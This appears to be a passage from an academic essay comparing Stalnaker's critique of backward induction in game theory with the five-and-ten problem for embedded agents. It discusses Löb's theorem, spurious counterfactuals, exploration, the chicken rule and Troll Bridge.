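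Theorists still treat Aumann's theorem as the standard result for common knowledge. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) cites it as such, then drops the assumption of common knowledge so that what players choose to disclose can create differences in what they know.

### Assumptions that bring backward induction back

Stalnaker proved in 1998 that backward induction follows from common belief in perfect rationality if a different agent moves at each point and everyone treats information about different agents as *epistemically independent*, so that learning something about one agent would not change anyone's beliefs about another. Suppose Carol, who has the same payoffs as Ann, makes the last move in the original tree. Ann's surprising first move then gives Bob no reason to doubt that Carol will take 3 rather than 0, so he continues.

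Asheim and Brunnschweiler add independent beliefs about different opponents to Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure. Their version always yields backward induction when each player moves only once and there are no relevant ties, but not necessarily when a player moves twice. The paradox does seem to come from repeated moves, because Bob can learn something about Ann's second move from her first. Beckmann doubts that independence is always reasonable even between different people, since Ann and Carol might share traits, like the two players in Aumann's business school example.

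If Ann makes both moves, backward induction requires Bob to treat her first move as no evidence about her second. Stalnaker accused Aumann of building this assumption into his definition of substantive rationality.

In *Keep "hoping" for rationality*, Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper (2009) assume instead that players have a *stable* belief in rationality, one that lasts throughout play and concerns only the choices still to come. Bob can therefore decide that Ann's first move was a mistake and still expect her to choose well at the end. Andrés Perea's "common belief in future rationality" also leads to backward induction. In *On the Epistemic Foundation for Backward Induction*, Asheim (1999) assumes common certain belief that the players' preferences are consistent, rather than that their choices are rational. Dov Samet's condition, as Beckmann describes it, is that all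 players make the same hypotheses about one another's rationality at every point.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) use *strong belief*, which a player keeps until information contradicts it. Pacuit and Roy (2012) called this the dominant view of when backward induction follows. In the original tree, Ann's decision to continue does not contradict her rationality, because she may be hoping for 3. If she is rational, she must intend to continue again, since "continue, then stop" can never earn her more than 1. Bob should therefore continue, and if Ann foresees this, she should continue too.

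The same principle makes Ann stop at once in the centipede game. If she continued, Bob would infer that she hoped to stop later with 4, so he would stop first. In games without relevant ties, common strong belief in rationality always gives the backward induction *outcome*. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) develops a version for cautious players and shows that it selects the strategies that survive repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. In the original tree, the second round of deletion removes Bob's plan to stop.

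These assumptions are all stronger than common belief in rationality at the start of play, so they don't refute Stalnaker, who denied only that the weaker assumption was enough to guarantee backward induction. But they raise the question of whether a sensible Bob would react as he does in the example.

### Is Bob's reaction plausible?

Beckmann argues that Bob's belief revision policy is circular. Bob concludes that Ann is irrational because she continued even though she knew he would stop. But he would stop only because he concludes that she is irrational. Beckmann also finds it odd that Bob believes Ann understands exactly how he will react, yet expects her to take 0 when she could have 3.

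This is a good objection to the original example, where Bob treats the move that backward induction recommends as a sign of irrationality. A more natural explanation is that Ann misjudged him and is trying to get 3. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) discusses two similar inferences in a different setting. One is that an unexpected move may hint at another that nobody has observed. This supports Stalnaker's claim that Bob may change his mind about Ann's later play. The other is that the player who made the unexpected move may have been aiming for a better result. This suggests that in this tree Bob should become more optimistic about her later play.

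Beckmann describes his charge as a plausibility argument, and Stalnaker's definition of rationality does not exclude the policy. The definition requires Bob to choose well given his beliefs and to revise them consistently, but it doesn't specify which explanation of a surprise he should prefer.

Beckmann tries to extend the charge to all games with perfect information in which no player is indifferent between outcomes. He assumes that common belief in perfect rationality survives along whatever path the players actually take, which seems too strong. In the centipede game, Ann may continue because she expects this to make Bob doubt her rationality, and Bob would then doubt it because she really has departed from backward induction.

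## How closely does this match the five-and-ten problem?

In Stalnaker's models, a theorist writes down what the players do and what they are certain of. An *embedded agent* is part of the world it reasons about, so it may have to work out its own choice from its own program. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the *five-and-ten problem* to show how this can go wrong. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money, so it should take the $10.

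Their example consists of two short programs that can refer to each other's code. A() is the bill that the agent takes, and U() is the amount that the universe then pays it:

```
U:  if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5,  return 5

A:  spend a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form
       "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
       where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
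    if the search finds a proof with x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 pays more. Demski and Garrabrant show that if the agent searches long enough for a proof, it always takes the $5, even though the $5 doesn't pay more.

### How the proof makes itself true

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". Suppose P has a proof and the search is long enough to reach it.

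1. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
2. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, and its logic counts an "if" sentence with a false condition as true, so the second half of P is true as well.

So if P is provable, P is true. This would be harmless if P had no proof, but it has one. The three steps above use only the text of the two programs, so the agent's formal system can carry them out and prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By *Löb's theorem* (Martin Löb, 1955), a system that can prove this statement can also prove P. The agent's system can therefore prove P, and the agent takes the $5.

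The theorem is surprising because one might expect a system to be able to prove, of any sentence, that a proof of it would make it true. In fact it can do this only for sentences that it can already prove. The argument for the theorem uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P":

1. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to S.
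2. The system can check the proof of S, so it can also prove that S is provable. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of P.
3. The system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove "if S is provable, then P is provable". By assumption, it can also prove "if P is provable, then P". Combining them, it proves "if S is provable, then P".
4. That sentence is equivalent to S, so the system has now proved S. It can therefore prove that S is provable, and P follows.

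An actual search has to stop at some point, so *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch derived in 2019. Once the limit is high enough, this kind of self-fulfilling search succeeds.

Demski and Garrabrant call the forecast of 0 for the $10 a *spurious counterfactual*. The correct forecast, "if A() = 10 then U() = 10", is also provable, directly from the universe's code. An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first and acts on whatever it finds would reach the correct forecasts first and take the $10. But if we replace the universe with a more complicated program that gives the same results, the correct forecasts become harder to prove. The spurious proof doesn't get much longer, so the agent may find it first.

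People can make absurd forecasts too. Someone who is sure that she will take the $10 might think "I'd have to be blind to take the $5". This does her no harm because she is taking the better bill. The program makes the same kind of mistake about the $10, and thinking for longer doesn't correct it.

### What Stalnaker's distinction adds

Demski and Garrabrant don't compare this problem with Stalnaker's paper, so the comparison is an interpretation. In both cases, someone judges an untaken action by a conditional whose truth or content comes from the agent's certainty about its own choice. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* gives a similar diagnosis without mentioning Stalnaker, blaming the five-and-ten problem on an attempt "to hack logical-if to substitute for counterfactual-if". Stalnaker had accused Aumann of a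 related confusion. In a passage that Bonanno quotes, he wrote that Aumann "equivocates between epistemic and causal 'if's".

Suppose an agent is sure that it will take the $5, and ranks three possible worlds like this:

```
most plausible     x    it takes the $5 and gets 5
                   y    it takes the $10 and gets nothing
least plausible    z    it takes the $10 and gets 10
```

Perhaps the agent thinks it would take the $10 only if its circuits were so badly damaged that it would then lose the money. If it learned that it had taken the $10, it would conclude that it was in y. This belief revision policy is coherent, and the epistemic counterfactual gives taking the $10 a value of 0. But taking the $10 doesn't damage any circuits. If we start from x and change only the action, we get z, so the causal counterfactual gives it a value of 10 and the agent should change its choice.

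The program's mistake is slightly different. A belief revision policy gives one consistent forecast for the $10, whereas the logical "if" allows every forecast once the agent has ruled the $10 out. Replacing the logical "if" with an epistemic one would remove the contradictory forecasts, but the remaining forecast could still be wrong because, as Bonanno notes, the principles of belief revision generally require only coherence.

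Nothing in Stalnaker's argument corresponds to Löb's theorem. The closest thing is the circularity that Beckmann found in Bob's reaction to Ann's surprising move, but Bob could just as coherently have reacted differently. The outcome for the five-and-ten program is fixed, because a long enough search is bound to find a proof.

### Working out what an impossible action would pay

The definition of a game specifies Ann's payoff for each combination of her strategy and Bob's. An embedded agent has to work out the link between its actions and their payoffs from a description of a world that includes itself. Someone outside the problem can replace the agent's program with another and see what happens. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent can't do this from the inside, where its functional relationship with the world "isn't an observable fact".

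The usual way to calculate a causal counterfactual is to imitate the outsider. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes the world with a set of equations, deletes the one that determines the action, and puts a chosen action into the others. If we replace A() with 10 in the universe's code, the universe pays 10. This is a fact about a different program, so what the agent can prove about itself doesn't affect it.

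That solves the original puzzle, but only because it is obvious where to make the replacement. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, note that the operation is undefined until someone specifies a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what. Suppose the universe runs two copies of the agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting looks better if we change only one copy's action, but cooperating looks better if we change both. We can't determine from the code alone which replacement represents the agent's choice.

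A further difficulty is that Stalnaker's framework treats a statement as the set of possible worlds where it is true, so his agents believe every logical truth. If the program outputs 5, that is a mathematical truth, and there is no possible world where the same program, run correctly, outputs 10. A plausibility ranking or similarity ordering therefore has no such world to select. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that embedded agents need *counterlogicals*, which are conditionals about logically impossible situations, and that most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't cover them. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, also think a decision theory for embedded agents needs such conditionals, and discuss one approach based on graphical models and another based on proof search.

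Philosophers have a milder version of this problem. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the past and the laws together rule out every action that a person doesn't take. On David Lewis's account, the most similar world where she acts differently contains a small violation of our laws just beforehand. This world is at least logically possible, but McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, discusses a case by Arif Ahmed where it leads to bad advice. Let L be a statement of the laws, which you are almost certain is true:

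| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | $1 | $0 |
| **Bet 2** | $0 | $1 |

You should clearly take Bet 1. But suppose you take it and L is true. The most similar world where you take Bet 2 contains a violation of the laws, so L is false there and Bet 2 wins. Bet 2 therefore looks at least as good as Bet 1, and causal decision theory permits it. Here the forecast for the untaken action is too good, whereas in the five-and-ten problem it is too bad. McNamara proposes letting context determine which worlds count as most similar, and he reports that Stalnaker has recently sketched a broadly similar response. It's hard to see how this would help the program, which has no possible world to choose from.

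### Can an agent avoid predicting its own choice?

Philosophers and embedded-agency researchers have both tried to solve their problems by not letting the agent be certain what it will do. Alvin Goldman held only that deliberation implies some doubt about whether one will do the act. Wolfgang Spohn made the stronger claim that an adequate model of a decision must not contain any probabilities for the agent's own acts.

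Bonanno, who models beliefs before choice, acknowledges drawbacks to this approach. A player who doesn't know what she will choose can't know that her choice will be rational. His models also can't determine whether her beliefs about untaken actions are true. He sees little value in adding this, since her rationality depends only on what she believes. But if the embedded agent believes that the $10 is worthless, taking the $5 is rational by this standard, and the five-and-ten problem is to explain what is wrong with that belief.

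In papers from 2002, James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz challenged Levi's view that deliberation crowds out prediction. Recent mathematical work also suggests that an agent can have probabilities for its own acts and still choose among them, which would count against the stronger versions of Levi's view. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) construct agents that predict both their own actions and what they will observe. These agents treat their choices as evidence about similar agents, and can therefore cooperate with a copy of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) studies a player who is uncertain of his own strategy even as he selects each move. He reasons either evidentially or causally about his next move, depending on how we define its value.

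But self-prediction does not always lead to good choices. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their agents approach an equilibrium in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs about the world and itself. This equilibrium doesn't seem to require true beliefs about actions that an agent never takes, so an agent could keep taking the $5.

It is also hard to stop a program that can read its own code from predicting itself. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an ideal reasoner who knows the code also knows the action. In the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), the forum version of this part of *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant considered a proof system that cannot prove what the agent does, but asked how anyone could build one.

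Everitt and colleagues instead require the agent's world model to give every available action a positive probability, even though the agent's actual policy is deterministic. This avoids dividing by zero, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that it often doesn't solve the problem. If an agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still go through within that 95%. The agent's predictions about actions it is unlikely to take may also be unreasonable. In an example from Rob Bensinger, an agent is confident that it always takes the left path, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to be disastrous, which may be its only reason for going left.

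*Musings on Exploration* points out that small probabilities can also magnify errors. If an agent gives taking the $10 a probability of 0.01, an error of 0.001 in its probability for "I take the $10 and it pays well" becomes an error of 0.1 in the conditional probability, because the agent divides by 0.01.

### Taking random actions

Another approach is to make the agent try each action, as in *epsilon-exploration*, where it occasionally acts at random. If it faces the five-and-ten problem a thousand times and takes the $10 in ten of them, it can learn that taking the $10 pays 10. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the others.

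A commenter called Gurkenglas showed how a little randomness could also block the argument from Löb's theorem. Suppose the agent prefers the $5 but still takes the $10 with a tiny probability ε. If it believes that the $10 pays nothing, its expected payoff is

(1 − ε) · 5 + ε · 0 = 5 − 5ε

but its true expected payoff is

(1 − ε) · 5 + ε · 10 = 5 + 5ε.

Acting on the false forecast no longer makes it true. Garrabrant replied that if the random bits don't affect the rest of the world, giving them to the agent amounts to giving it a causal counterfactual. The assumption that the bits don't affect the rest of the world resembles Stalnaker's causal independence.

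Garrabrant also described a case where the problem might return through a second agent. Two agents with the same code each face the five-and-ten problem, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the probability that an agent takes the $10. If it can prove its twin will match it, its expected payoff is 5 + 5p. If it can also use Löb's theorem to prove its twin takes the $5, its expected payoff is 5 − 5p. If the agent takes the $5 when its proofs give conflicting formulas, so does its twin, which completes the self-fulfilling proof. Gurkenglas answered that each twin has its own random bits, so neither can prove they will match. The argument then fails, but only because the randomness makes the twins partly independent.

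Exploration can also mislead an agent, because an action may have different results when the agent takes it at random. *Musings on Exploration* illustrates this with *Troll Bridge*. The agent gets 0.5 for staying put and 1 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses as an exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that crosses only when exploring always sees the bridge explode, so it otherwise stays put and gets 0.5, even though it would get 1 by crossing deliberately.

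Demski and Garrabrant give an example with the opposite error. A would-be security guard faces an interviewer who can read his character or his code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may dismiss it as an anomaly. But if the applicant concludes from this that stealing is worthwhile and makes it his policy, the interviewer will notice and won't hire him. Garrabrant also noted that some experiments, such as an agent switching itself off, are irreversible.

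### Doing what one has proved one will not do

The *chicken rule* avoids random actions. If the agent proves that it will take one bill, it takes the other. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, describes this as playing chicken with the universe, because the agent is ready to make any prediction of its action false.

The rule blocks the spurious proof. The universe's code shows that taking the $10 pays 10, but under P it pays 0. If the agent proved both payoffs, it could conclude that it won't take the $10, and the rule would then make it take the $10. This can't happen if its proof system is sound, so the agent never proves P. Garrabrant says that, given enough time, such an agent will prove the correct forecasts for both bills.

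He also pointed out a weakness in the rule, which assumes that the agent draws every consequence of what it has proved. An agent that doesn't might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5". The rule wouldn't apply, and the agent could use the longer sentence to complete the self-fulfilling argument.

The version of Troll Bridge for agents that search for proofs causes trouble even if the agent draws every consequence. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because its proof system is inconsistent. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. If it crosses anyway, it must have found a conflicting proof or applied the chicken rule. Either would mean that its system is inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge. This shows that if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing does lead to one, and by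 Löb's theorem the agent can therefore prove it. So the agent doesn't cross, although its system is consistent and the bridge is safe.

Some self-fulfilling proofs are useful, so banning all of them would be a mistake. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots play each other, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. Löb's theorem therefore guarantees that such a proof exists. An opponent that defects cannot exploit either program.

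In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski notes that an agent can easily pass Troll Bridge by using causal decision theory in a broad sense that allows any notion of counterfactuals, physical or logical. This is close to Stalnaker's distinction between what an action would bring about and what someone would infer from it. But the agent still needs a way to work out the right counterfactuals from a description of a world that contains its own program.
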